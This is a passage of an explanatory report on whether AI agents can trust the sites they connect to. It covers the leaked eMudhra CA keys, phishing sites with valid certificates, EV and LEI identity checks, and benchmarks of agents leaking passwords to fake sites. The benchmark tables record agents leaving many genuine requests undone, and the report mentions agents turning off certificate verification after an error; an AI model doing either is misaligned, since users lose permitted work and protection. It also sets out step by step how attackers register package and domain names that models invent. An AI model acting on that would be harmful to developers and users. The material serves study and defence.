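| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days |
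| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days |

The main argument for the schedule is that the facts behind a certificate go out of date, because domains change hands and keys leak. Under the old limits, a certificate could still be valid 796 days after the domain check behind it (up to 398 days before issue and 398 after). From 2029 the maximum will be 57 days. If a thief copies a key at a random point in the certificate's life and no client learns of the revocation, he can use it for half that life on average, or 199 days under the old limits and about 24 under the new ones.

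Supporters also want to force automation, since few organisations can replace every certificate by hand eight times a year. *Certificate Lifecycle Management*, in which the Indian CA eMudhra advertises its own software, calls manual tracking unsustainable at that pace. Automation would also make it easier to replace many certificates at once after an accident. But each renewal is another chance for something to break, and old equipment often can't renew automatically.

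None of this limits a thief who has a CA's key, because he can sign a new certificate at any time and put any dates on it.

### The eMudhra keys

On 17 October 2026, a security researcher known as Wayne reported that he held the private keys of eight of eMudhra's intermediate certificates. Wayne found the flaw while running a check against a shared database of CA certificates, according to *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (Markovic, 2026). As proof, he signed the message "We have a problem here - Wayne" with each key.

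Wayne found the keys without breaking into anything. They used an elliptic curve called P-384, where the private key is a number d and the public key is d × G, the sum of d copies of a fixed point G under the curve's addition rules. Computing d × G from d is easy, but working back to d is impractical if d is a random 384-bit number, because there are about 10^115 possibilities. But eMudhra's eight values of d were only 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237.

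In *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, Helme (2026) describes recovering all eight private keys on his laptop in under a second. He computed 1 × G, 2 × G, 3 × G and so on until he had matched the public key in each certificate. He points out that the certificates looked normal, because the point 4 × G is a valid public key and passes every check of the certificate's structure.

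eMudhra traced the keys to a ceremony on 30 April 2025, at which its staff generated a batch of 24 intermediates. Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* explains that a faulty script created a second, weak set of keys alongside the proper ones. The two sets had similar labels, and the weak keys went into the requests for certificates. Six of the eight intermediates were for websites and two for signing software. In May 2025 Sectigo, another CA, *cross-signed* all eight, meaning that it issued a second certificate for each key under one of its own roots. Clients could then accept the keys through either company.

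There may have been an early warning. Mozilla's *eMudhra*, the bug-tracker entry for the incident, links to a 2025 case. In it, eMudhra told Mozilla that it had signed revocation lists for six intermediates with the wrong private key on 29 May, a month after the ceremony. If these were the same six intermediates, the confusion between the two sets of keys had already caused a visible error, and nobody traced it to its cause.

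The response to Wayne's report was fast:

| Date in October 2026 | Action |
| --- | --- |
| 17, 19:45 UTC | Chrome blocks the website intermediates, 100 minutes after Google received the report |
| 17, 22:59 UTC | Firefox blocks them, just under three hours after Mozilla received it |
| 18 | eMudhra revokes all eight |
| 19 | Apple blocks them, and Sectigo revokes its cross-signed copies |
| 20 | Microsoft blocks them. Mozilla announces the incident and removes eMudhra's root from the list that other software copies |
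| 22 | eMudhra announces that it will stop selling website certificates |

MK's *eMudhra certificates carried keys anyone could guess, forcing a global cleanup* gives the time of Chrome's block and the date of Sectigo's revocation. Chrome and Firefox users did not have to install or restart anything. Chrome blocked the keys themselves, so one entry covered both eMudhra's certificate and Sectigo's copy (Google, *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates*, 2026).

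#### Whether anyone used them

Anyone could have obtained the keys for nearly 18 months. A browser that enforces CT would have rejected a forged certificate unless the forger had entered it in the public logs. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), the public information page about the incident, reports that the logs contain no entries under the eight intermediates for that period, and concludes that attackers could not have deceived Firefox, Chrome, Edge or Safari. This argument fails only if log operators issued timestamps and then hid the entries.

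It doesn't cover the two code-signing keys, because CAs don't have to log code-signing certificates. It also doesn't cover software that ignores CT. Otto (2026), in *eMudhra kills its certificate business after researchers cracked its private keys*, reports that India's computer emergency response team had seen no malicious use by 21 October, but such a team would have little chance of seeing a forged certificate that only its victim receives.

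People tried the keys once they were public. Cloudflare began recording connections that involved them and published its findings in *4 real?* (2026). According to an automated news digest, AiSeek's *Cloudflare logged about 22,000 TLS handshake attempts using eight weak eMudhra keys* (2026), those 22,000 attempts came in one week, and in about 160 of them the certificate didn't cover the name requested. The count is hard to interpret because many of the attempts may have come from people testing their own systems. One forged certificate bore a time less than an hour after the announcement, but a forger can write any time he likes.

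### Certificate checking outside browsers

According to Helme, most other software by default trusts a file of root certificates on the disk and doesn't check revocation or enforce CT. He names curl (a command-line tool for fetching web addresses), git, package managers, and programs written in Python, Node.js, Go and Java. The revocations of 18 and 19 October made no difference to any of these, and agents use them constantly.

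Each piece of software therefore needed its own repair. The incident page lists patched versions for Go, Node.js, curl's root file, several Linux distributions and many others, with some patches still pending. Many Python programs take their roots from a package called certifi, but pip and uv, which install Python packages, each had a separate fix. One machine can easily hold four or five lists of trusted roots, and updating the operating system may leave some of them unchanged. Ivezic (2026), in *eMudhra CA Key Failure Is a Q-Day Rehearsal for Web PKI*, expects the cleanup of Linux systems, language runtimes and containers to take years in some cases.

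Suppose the agent that pays the Acme invoice runs in a container built in September 2026. It uses Python to fetch the payment details from acme.example, but a thief has diverted its traffic with a forged DNS reply. He signs a certificate for acme.example with the private key 4. The signature, dates and name all pass the software's checks, so the agent accepts the thief's account number. If the agent had opened the page in an updated Chrome, the connection would have failed. Until the operator rebuilds the container, the agent's safety depends on which tool it picks.

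Installing software is riskier than reading a web page. Helme notes that many tools are installed by downloading a script over an encrypted connection and running it with no further check of its origin. Automated build systems do the same while holding passwords and signing keys.

A plain file of roots also can't exclude eight intermediates while keeping their root, so Mozilla removed eMudhra's root entirely for software that copies its list. Jackson warned in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* that people using such software would lose access to some servers. Markovic gives eMudhra's estimate that about 30,000 customer certificates needed replacing. Mozilla's tracker records complaints that two Indian government sites no longer loaded. Removing eMudhra's root doesn't help a client that still trusts the Sectigo root, because the second chain still works.

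#### The 2012 study

*The Most Dangerous Code in the World* (Martin Georgiev and colleagues, 2012) had shown long before that certificate checking outside browsers was unreliable. In tests, many programs accepted certificates that they should have refused, including ones for the wrong name. The programs that failed included a library for Amazon's cloud service and the software kits that Amazon and PayPal gave merchants for taking payments.

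According to the study, confusing programming interfaces caused most of the errors. In curl's library, for example, the safe value of one setting was 2. Programmers wrote "true" instead. Their language converted this to 1, which made curl check only that the certificate contained some name. curl's developers soon changed the library to reject 1.

Those programs skipped a check they could have made. In the eMudhra case, well-written programs made every check they were built to make and would still have accepted a forgery. An agent can have both problems. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2012 study with agent frameworks, so it isn't known how many of them verify certificates properly. An agent that writes its own code can also bring back the old fault if it responds to a certificate error by turning off verification, using curl's `-k` option or `verify=False` in Python's most popular web library.

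### Who decides

eMudhra left the market in less than a week, after four companies had blocked its keys. A CA can lose its place without any leaked key as well. In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Entrust, a CA with many large banks and governments among its customers. Google cited years of rule-breaking and unkept promises to improve. Entrust had, among other things, issued thousands of certificates that broke the industry's rules and been slow to revoke them. Mozilla and Apple announced similar decisions, and Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo in 2025.

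When Chrome withdrew trust from Entrust, it used Certificate Transparency (CT) logs to avoid disrupting existing customers. It kept accepting certificates with a log timestamp from before the cut-off in November 2024 and rejected later ones. Entrust could not backdate these timestamps, as it could the dates in the certificates themselves. A client that ignores CT can't apply this rule, so it has to either keep accepting all Entrust certificates or reject some that browsers still accept.

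The industry's rules allow a CA 24 hours to revoke a certificate after a key compromise and five days for most other faults. Enforcement is less predictable. When Microsoft, which runs both a CA and a root program, missed a five-day deadline, a commenter in Mozilla's *Microsoft PKI Services* asked whether, after what had happened to Entrust, Microsoft was simply "hoping they remain a trusted CA".

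In 2026, CESNET had to ask administrators to replace certificates within days because their certificate authority (CA) had broken its own written policy. *Information on HARICA Incidents*, CESNET's notice to users of the Czech academic network, describes the CA/Browser Forum as primarily controlled by Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla. DigiCert, one of the largest CAs, is reorganising its root certificates because the same four companies will require separate roots for separate purposes.

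Chrome's plan to reject CAs with P-256 keys from 15 March 2027 shows how much one company can do alone. The announcement on 3 December gave website owners 102 days to replace about a quarter of all unexpired certificates. Visitors to a site that misses the deadline will see a full-page warning (Pogorelec, 2026, *Chrome's March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline*). A 200-day certificate issued the day before the announcement would otherwise have lasted until June. If certificates had already been limited to 47 days, ordinary renewals could have replaced them within the 102 days.

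Google runs both a browser and a CA, so it could be tempted to favour its own CA. There is no sign of that here, since its own CA issued most of the certificates affected. The case for giving browser makers this power is that they can act within hours and must answer to users whose traffic is at risk. Site owners have little say in decisions that can take their sites offline. The makers of curl and Python also have little say, and must either copy the browsers' decisions or make their own.

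Chrome's change won't protect an agent that uses other software. If somebody finds a practical way to forge P-256 signatures, every client that still accepts those CAs will be in the same position as curl and Python before the eMudhra patches, but with far more CAs.

### Matching a browser

An agent's network client would need several things to give the protection that an updated browser gives:

- a list of trusted roots that updates every few hours, separately from the container or program;
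- a way to block one key, or to reject a CA's certificates after a certain date, without dropping a whole root;
- enforcement of CT, with a current list of accepted logs;
- revocation data that arrives in the background, as with CRLite;
- one verifier for all the agent's tools, with settings that the agent can't change.

Most of the parts needed to withdraw trust already exist. The difficulty is that each of an agent's tools comes with its own certificate verifier. An operator could send all outgoing traffic through a proxy that checks certificates for them, but the proxy would have to decrypt everything the agent sends, including passwords, and anyone who broke into the proxy could read it too. Using the operating system's verifier avoids this, but many tools would have to be changed to call it.

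The operator also has to choose what happens when the data is stale. Chrome stops enforcing CT when its list of logs is about ten weeks old, because otherwise sites would stop loading for anyone with an old copy. Jackson told software makers that a client needed no repair for eMudhra if it reliably checked revocation and refused to connect when it couldn't complete the check. Few people would accept such refusals in ordinary browsing, where one innocent failure in 1,000 is a constant nuisance. An agent that pays 50 invoices a month would have such a failure less than once a year, and could try again the next morning.

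## Verified names that belong to the wrong party

An agent with all the protections of an updated browser would still pay the thief at acme-billing.example. His certificate is genuine and appears in the public logs, and nobody has a reason to revoke it. The thief is *phishing*, which means posing as a trusted party to obtain passwords or money. According to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), the public and members of this industry association reported 1,069,681 phishing sites between April and June.

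### The premise that fails

It is tempting to reason that the connection is authenticated, and therefore the agent is dealing with Acme. That inference needs five premises:

1. The server holds the private key that matches its certificate.
2. A CA that the client trusts signed the certificate, which binds the key to a domain name.
3. The CA was right, and whoever runs the server controls the domain.
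4. The domain in the certificate is the one the agent asked for.
5. The domain the agent asked for belongs to the company the user means.

The client checks premises 1, 2 and 4 on every connection. It relies on the CA for premise 3, and the registry hijacks of September 2026 showed how that can go wrong. For acme-billing.example, the first four premises are true but premise 5 is false, and TLS has no step that tests it.

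Premise 5 can fail in several ways. The address may never have belonged to Acme, because it is a look-alike or a language model made it up. Acme may have let the domain lapse, and a stranger may now own it. Or two companies may be called Acme, and the agent may have the correct domain for the wrong one.

### Look-alike, misleading and lapsed names

A look-alike domain costs a few dollars. Pieter Agten and colleagues followed misspellings of the 500 most popular sites for seven months and reported in 2015 that squatters targeted 95% of the sites, though many squatters only showed advertisements. Some look-alikes are impossible to spot by eye. In 2017 Xudong Zheng registered a domain made entirely of Cyrillic letters, which Chrome and Firefox displayed as "apple.com". The DNS stores that name as xn--80ak6aa92e.com, so a program that compares names character by character can distinguish it from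 the real apple.com, provided the program has the right name to compare with.

Getting a certificate for such a domain is routine. eSecurity Planet's *Suspected Phishing Sites Use Valid TLS Certificates to Mimic WhatsApp and Instagram* (2026) describes suspected imitation sites that got certificates on 10 August from authorities including Let's Encrypt and Google's CA.

Misleading subdomains exploit the direction in which domain names work. Ownership runs from right to left, so acme.example.pay-desk.example belongs to whoever registered pay-desk.example.

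Free hosting makes this even easier, because the thief's page sits under a well-known company's domain. When a user asked the AI search engine Perplexity for the login address of the American bank Wells Fargo, the top link was a fake login page on Google Sites, according to Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*. The domain and the certificate both belong to Google. Customers' pages are distinguished only by the part of the address after the domain, which certificates don't cover.

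*PhiShark2026* (Çolhak, Demirkıran and colleagues, 2026) recorded 33,387 visits to phishing pages between April and August 2026, and 45% of the pages were on free hosting. Certificate logs are little help in finding the pages on free hosting. *Phishing in the Noise* (Nowak, Mazurczyk and Syta, 2026) found that the features detectors look for in certificates, logs and addresses depended more on whether a page was on a free host than on whether it was fraudulent.

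Lapsed domains are a different problem, because the agent's name for the company was once correct. When an owner stops paying, the registry eventually deletes the registration and anyone can take the name. Tobias Lauinger and colleagues found in 2017 that buyers re-registered 10% of deleted .com domains the same day.

In 2024, the security firm watchTowr paid $20 for a lapsed domain that had once hosted .mobi's WHOIS server, which listed contact details for the owners of .mobi domains. The registry had moved the server years before, but within days more than 135,000 systems had queried the old address. Some belonged to certificate authorities, which still used WHOIS contacts to validate domains. At least one authority would have accepted a contact address chosen by watchTowr for microsoft.mobi.

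Remembering a supplier's domain doesn't protect the agent if the domain changes hands, because the stored name still matches. The server's key will be new, but websites change their keys so often that few clients would treat a new key as a warning.

### How many phishing sites have certificates

By 2018 the browser's padlock was a poor sign that a site was honest, though many people still took it as one. CircleID's *Half of Phishing Sites in the Wild Have SSL Certificates* (2018) reports that the security company PhishLabs found HTTPS on 49% of phishing sites in the third quarter of that year, up from 25% a year earlier.

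Recent figures are much higher, though none is a direct count of valid certificates. Zscaler's *ThreatLabz 2026 Phishing and Initial Access Report* (2026) reports that 95.2% of phishing activity arrived over encrypted connections. That figure measures traffic the company blocked for its customers, so a site with many visits is counted many times.

Çolhak and colleagues obtained TLS data for 95.4% of their phishing visits and 98.6% of their visits to honest sites. They don't report how many of the certificates would have passed a browser's checks. But more than 90% of the phishing certificates came from Let's Encrypt or Google's CA, both of which browsers trust. So in at least 86% of all phishing visits, the site presented a certificate from one of those two CAs.

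An agent therefore learns almost nothing about whether a page is fraudulent from its use of TLS. If one page in 1,000 is fraudulent, then on these figures the chance of fraud for a page that uses TLS is one in 1,033. Better encryption isn't a sign of honesty either. *Characterizing the Trust Dilemma* (Lindkvist, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) compared 500 phishing domains with 6,080 popular ones and found that the phishing domains made more use of recommended ciphers and the latest version of TLS. The sample included only phishing sites that used HTTPS, so it can't show how common HTTPS is among phishing sites. The researchers suggest that phishers rent modern hosting services with good default settings.

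One study seems to contradict this. In *TLS Certificate and Domain Feature Analysis of Phishing Domains*, Pelekoudas, Bolis and colleagues (2026) found certificates for only 35.4% of 762 Danish phishing domains. They searched for the certificates in a commercial index and did not connect to the sites. The index also had no certificates for 57.4% of the less-visited domains they used for comparison, so gaps in the index could explain much of the low figure.

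Domain age is a better clue. Çolhak and colleagues found that 21% of the phishing domains were at most a week old, counting only those that weren't on free hosting and whose age they could establish, while 91.5% of the honest domains were over five years old. But the honest domains came from a list of the ten million most authoritative domains on the web, which probably wouldn't include a small new supplier. Pelekoudas and colleagues found that phishing domains often resembled less-visited Danish domains, and that they couldn't reliably distinguish the two by any single feature.

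CAs could refuse to issue certificates for suspicious names. For *Security Analysis on Practices of Certificate Authorities in the HTTPS Phishing Ecosystem*, researchers posed as phishers and applied for certificates. The CAs failed to check high-risk domains and rarely revoked a certificate when the researchers reported it. Let's Encrypt argued in 2015 that CAs are poor judges of websites because they know little about what a site contains. That seems right for acme-billing.example, which could be the real Acme's billing site.

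### Extended validation

Extended validation (EV) was the web's main attempt to certify organisations as well as domains. Under rules that the CA/Browser Forum adopted in 2007, the CA does roughly the following:

1. It looks the company up in an official register, and records its exact legal name, registration number and place of registration.
2. It confirms the company's address and that it is really in business. A company less than three years old may have to show that it has a bank account, for example.
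3. It contacts the company through details from an independent source, and confirms that the person applying has the authority to do so.
4. It tests that the applicant controls the domain.
5. A second employee reviews the file before the CA issues the certificate.

Browsers used to reward this effort by showing the company's name in green beside the address.

In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky. The well-known payment company is registered in Delaware. Willison's *12th December 2017* (2017) records that Carroll paid $100 to set up the company and $77 for an EV certificate. Bram.us' *Extended Validation Is Broken* (2018) quotes Carroll as saying that it took less than an hour of his time. Apple's Safari then showed only "Stripe, Inc" in place of his site's address, so he didn't need a convincing domain. Another researcher, James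 Burton, registered a British company called "Identity Verified" and got a certificate in that name.

In March 2018, Comodo revoked the certificate it had issued to Carroll. The company, later renamed Sectigo, confirms this in *On Comodo CA’s Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate*. By April another CA had issued him a new one. A participant on Mozilla's policy mailing list was "aghast", but Ryan Sleevi, who worked on Chrome, replied that the certificate fully complied with the rules (Hardeman, Carroll and Sleevi, 2018). Helme, in *The power to revoke lies with the CA*, also considers Comodo's certificate properly issued, because registered company names aren't guaranteed to be unique worldwide. Everything in the certificate was true, since Carroll's company existed, had that name and controlled that site.

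Some CAs checked for duplicate names. DigiCert (2018) compared each order with the EV certificates it had already issued, and if another customer had one for an organisation with the same name, it normally asked that customer to confirm the request. This check can't detect a duplicate whose certificate came from a different CA. It also leaves DigiCert to settle disputes in which both companies may have a legal right to the name, and DigiCert admitted that its process for settling them was not well defined.

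Apple removed the company name from Safari in 2018, and Chrome and Firefox moved it into a panel behind the address bar in autumn 2019. Carroll's demonstration contributed, but Google's main reason was that displaying the name didn't affect what people did. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (2019), by Christopher Thompson and colleagues at Google, reports that hiding the name from a sample of Chrome users didn't noticeably change their behaviour. A missing name is an easy warning to overlook. Many companies also trade under a brand that differs from their legal name, so an honest site could display a name its customers had never heard of.

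These objections are weaker for software. A program can require an EV certificate every time, and it can read fields that browsers left out of the address bar. Carroll's certificate and the real Stripe's looked the same there because browsers showed the name and at most the country. The certificates also contained the place of registration and the registration number, which together identify one company. If the user's firm has Acme's registration number on a signed contract, the agent's software can check that it exactly matches the number in the certificate. But most legitimate sites have no EV certificate, so an agent that required one would refuse most suppliers. The agent also has to get the registration number from somewhere other than the site it is checking.

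### Legal Entity Identifiers

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that identifies a single company or other legal entity, so the two Stripes would have different LEIs. Financial regulators promoted it after the 2008 crisis, during which they had struggled to work out which companies inside a failing bank owed what to whom. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), based in Switzerland, oversees the organisations that issue the codes. Each code leads to a free public record with the entity's legal name, address and registration number, and often its parent company.

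The last two characters are check digits. To test a code, replace each letter with a number, from A = 10 to Z = 35, and read the result as one long number N. The code is well formed if

N mod 97 = 1

This catches nearly all typing errors. It would also catch most codes that a model made up, because only about one random code in 100 passes. Looking up the code in the public record would catch the rest.

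An LEI doesn't prove who is using it, since anyone can copy Acme's code onto an invoice. The *verifiable LEI* (vLEI), which GLEIF introduced in 2022, adds signatures. GLEIF signs credentials for approved issuers, and an issuer signs a credential that binds Acme's LEI to a key Acme controls. Credentials for Acme's officers and staff can build on that one. The recipient of a signed invoice follows the chain of credentials back to GLEIF and checks that nobody has revoked any of them.

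Supporters point out that regulators in many countries already use the LEI, and that it covers companies from all those countries' separate registers in one system. The chain also shows whom a person or program is acting for. A GLEIF paper makes this case for payments by AI agents (McConvey, 2026, *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent*).

How much the vLEI would help with the Acme invoice depends on whether the user's firm already has Acme's LEI on file. The table assumes that the agent refuses any invoice without a valid vLEI signature.

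| What the thief does | Acme's LEI is on file | Acme's LEI is not on file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sends an invoice from acme-billing.example without registering a company | Fails, because he can't sign | Fails, because he can't sign |
| Registers his own company called Acme and gets it a vLEI | Fails, because the code is different | Succeeds, because the signature is valid |
| Changes the account number on Acme's signed invoice | Fails, because the signature no longer matches | Fails, unless he signs it again as his own Acme |
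| Steals Acme's signing key | Succeeds until Acme revokes the key | Succeeds until Acme revokes the key |

Without a stored code, the vLEI doesn't stop Carroll's trick (second row). It gives each company an unambiguous name, but somebody still has to know which company the user means. A signed invoice shows which account the signer asked for, but doesn't prove that the account belongs to the signer.

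The other difficulty is that only about three million entities have an LEI, a small fraction of the world's businesses, and far fewer have the signed form. A small supplier such as Acme has little reason to pay for a code every year unless a bank or customer demands it. An agent that accepted only signed invoices would currently refuse nearly every invoice it received.

### Package names that models invent

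A language model can also produce a name that belongs to nobody, because it composes names that fit the pattern of those in its training data. Researchers have studied this most in programming, where a model's code often calls for packages, which are ready-made pieces of software from a public registry. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Installing a package can immediately run its author's code with whatever access the agent has.

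In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Joseph Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. *PackMonitor* (2026) gives the overall rate as 19.7%. The 16 models invented 205,474 different names. When Spracklen and colleagues ran a sample of the prompts ten more times, 43% of the invented names appeared every time.

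That repetition lets an attacker profit, because he can find out in advance which mistakes a model will make. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, sets out the attack, which comes down to this:

1. The attacker asks popular models many programming questions and collects the packages that don't exist.
2. He registers the best of those names and uploads malicious code. Both registries accept new packages without review, from anyone with an email address.
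3. Somebody else asks a model a similar question, and it produces the same name.
4. The developer, or the agent, installs the package, and the attacker's code runs.

Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word *slopsquatting* for this, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026). Until the second step, the mistake is nearly harmless because the installation fails with an error. After that step, the installation succeeds. The connection to the registry is authentic, and so is the package, in the sense that it is exactly what its publisher uploaded.

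Churilov repeated the experiment in April 2026 with five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and checked the names against the live registries in November. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models named did not exist. The open model did no worse than the others. The best result barely differed from the best of 2024. An earlier version of the paper had put the rates about a quarter higher, largely because it counted correct code as wrong when a Python program loaded a package under a different name from the one used to install it, as Python programs often do.

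Of the invented names, 104 came from all five models, so registering one of them could affect customers of several companies. On average, each of these names came up about once in 7,700 answers. If agents answered a million similar questions and installed whatever the code called for, a single registered name would get up to about 130 installations. Churilov estimates that a search of this size for invented names costs about $1,160.

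Attackers haven't exploited this on a large scale so far. Of the 2,282 names that at least one model invented, people registered 25 within about six months, and one of those packages is known to have carried malware. Some of the others may belong to researchers or defenders. But the models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

These rates come from models without a search tool, and stronger models have come out since. An agent that looks each package up first will avoid most names that don't exist, but a name's existence doesn't prove that the package is the right one. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own machine, and half of the names its detector flagged were already on PyPI as low-quality look-alikes of well-known projects.

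A user's own mistake can cause the same failure. In one test from *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), the prompt asked for help with an npm package that doesn't exist, and 16 of 17 models responded as if it did. Even the model with the lowest overall rate of such errors described another non-existent package as coming from Microsoft, which would give a developer less reason to check it.

### Web addresses that models invent

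Models invent web addresses too. In 2025 Netcraft, an anti-phishing company, asked models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands. The answers contained 97 different domains. The brands owned 64 of them, 28 were unregistered or inactive, and five belonged to unrelated businesses.

Netcraft counted distinct domains, which doesn't support its conclusion that more than one user in three could end up at the wrong site. A model that gave the right address 90 times and ten different wrong ones once each would produce 11 distinct domains, ten of them wrong, although only 10% of its answers were wrong. Netcraft also found that smaller banks fared worse than global brands, probably because the training data mentions smaller banks less. A supplier like Acme would be even more obscure.

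*Phantom Squatting*, a June 2026 study by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, was much larger. It put 685,339 prompts about 913 brands to two small models from 2025 and collected 2.1 million addresses. The researchers designed the prompts to elicit invented addresses, so the results don't show how often ordinary users would see one. They report about 250,000 unregistered domains that an attacker could buy. That figure is hard to reconcile with their own breakdown, in which only about 87,630 of the addresses had an invented domain.

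In one of Unit 42's case studies, models produced several addresses on 8 March 2026 under a domain that resembled that of a postal service's online marketplace. Somebody registered the domain on 31 March and used it for a phishing site that collected card details and identity documents. The attacker had built the site with an AI coding assistant, but this doesn't show that a model had suggested the domain. In another case, a thief had registered a domain imitating a bank in the United Arab Emirates 11 months before Unit 42's models produced the same name. Models produce names that people also find plausible, so an agent that guesses an address can reach a domain that a thief chose to fool people.

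## Experiments on whether agents check identities

An agent that reaches a false site does no harm until it hands over a password or a payment. Researchers measure how often that happens by giving agents ordinary tasks with a false target somewhere in them. A fair test needs four things:

- a task that a real user might set, such as logging in to pay a bill;
- a false target that the agent has some way of recognising;
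- genuine targets that look much the same;
- a log of what the agent submitted, because its own account may be wrong.

Without genuine targets, an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score. Let L be the share of false sites to which the agent gives information, and R the share of genuine sites where it fails to act. One combined score is

balanced accuracy = ((1 − L) + (1 − R)) / 2

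An agent that refuses every request scores 50%, and so does one that complies with every request.

### A vault of passwords

*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) is a test of this kind built around 15 fictional services, including banks, shops and health providers. The agent has a vault of invented passwords, card numbers, identity records and medical details. It works in a simulator that logs every submission, where it can open pages, submit forms and, in some tests, reply to emails.

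In the login test, the user gives the agent a web address and asks it to sign in to a named service. In the inbox test, the user asks the agent only to sort some emails, one of which leads to a login page. Each fake site has a real counterpart.

| Model | Login test: leaked to false sites | Login test: genuine logins not attempted | Inbox test: leaked | Inbox test: genuine requests left undone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
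| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.7% | 12.8% | 41.4% | 45.3% |

Every model leaked less in the inbox test but left far more genuine requests undone. The last column may overstate the problem, because a user who asks an agent to sort her inbox hasn't asked it to log in to her bank.

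The false sites differ from the genuine ones in one of eight ways. This table gives leak rates in the login test for four of the models, with 32 scenarios for each cue:

| Cue | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right domain, no HTTPS | 87.5% | 90.6% | 87.5% | 81.2% |
| Wrong ending (kestrel-credit.invalid for kestrel-credit.example) | 34.4% | 43.8% | 40.6% | 75.0% |
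| Page shows one service, domain belongs to another | 15.6% | 25.0% | 37.5% | 81.2% |
| Service's name placed under an unrelated domain | 9.4% | 21.9% | 37.5% | 81.2% |
| One-letter misspelling | 6.2% | 9.4% | 37.5% | 75.0% |
| Bare numerical address | 6.2% | 34.4% | 37.5% | 93.8% |
| Look-alike character | 0.0% | 15.6% | 37.5% | 43.8% |
| Certificate warning before the login page | 0.0% | 9.4% | 56.2% | 81.2% |

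Cases where the site lacked HTTPS make up much of the total. Without those cases, Sonnet 5's leak rate would be about 10% and Opus 4.8's about 23%. An agent that checks only the domain finds nothing wrong in them, even though a site without HTTPS presents no certificate and anyone on the network path could be answering in its place.

The wrong ending fooled Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 more than any other false address did, because the services are fictional and no model could have learned from its training data whether kestrel-credit ends in ".example" or ".invalid". In half the runs, the agent had no other way to find out, and a person who had never dealt with the company could not have known either.

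#### What the list of official domains changed

In a quarter of the runs, the agent received the services' official domains, with an instruction to compare the page's domain exactly and stop if it didn't match. The results for the login test were:

| Model | Leaked, no guidance | Leaked, with domains | Genuine logins not attempted, no guidance | Genuine logins not attempted, with domains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
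| Sonnet 5 | 31.2% | 12.5% | 25.5% | 1.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 46.9% | 12.0% | 18.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64.1% | 25.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 71.9% | 22.4% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 83.3% | 20.3% | 14.1% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.5% | 54.7% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 71.9% | 5.2% | 15.6% |

Five of the seven models improved on both measures. Comparing a site's domain with the official one can't reveal missing HTTPS or a certificate warning, because the domain is correct in both cases. An agent that compared domains perfectly but ignored both cues would leak in 25% of cases. If it heeded certificate warnings but ignored missing HTTPS, it would leak in 12.5%. All five commercial models still leaked in between 12% and 25% of cases. Ahmed and colleagues don't break these runs down by cue, but the figures suggest that the commercial models rarely misjudged a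 domain once they had the official one to compare it with.

A tool that did the comparison for the agent gave similar results, with leak rates of 12.5% to 20.3% for the same five models. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the domains from that of the instruction to use them. General advice to act safely changed leak rates by less than eight percentage points in either direction, but that advice didn't mention domains.

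The user's wording also affected the results. When the user asked the agent to check the address first, all seven models leaked less, but GPT-5-mini did not attempt 46.9% of the genuine logins. Urgent requests, which work well on people, produced fewer leaks than neutral ones in six of the seven models.

A third test gave the agent a phishing email about a matter that did need attention. The agent could find the true address in the vault, or its domain in an older email. GPT-5-mini did best, logging in at the true address without leaking anything in 27.7% of the cases where this was possible. Opus 4.8 never logged in and never leaked anything. It nearly always flagged the email instead, which many people would prefer for emails about their bank.

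### Rebuilt scam sites

A thief doesn't have to imitate a known company. For *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam sites, including fake shops, investment schemes and rental listings, and 53 legitimate sites for comparison. The agent starts on the site with an ordinary request, such as booking a flat, and counts as deceived if it takes the final step, usually a payment. At least one sign of the fraud always appears on the screen before that step. The researchers had to add the sign to about half the sites, because the original fraud showed only after the victim paid.

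Scam sites deceived GPT-5.6 Luna in 11% of runs, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8 Flash in 18%, Kimi K3 in 23%, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 35%. All six models completed at least 94% of the tasks on legitimate sites. The failures were concentrated on certain sites, since 186 of the scam sites deceived no model and 13 deceived all six.

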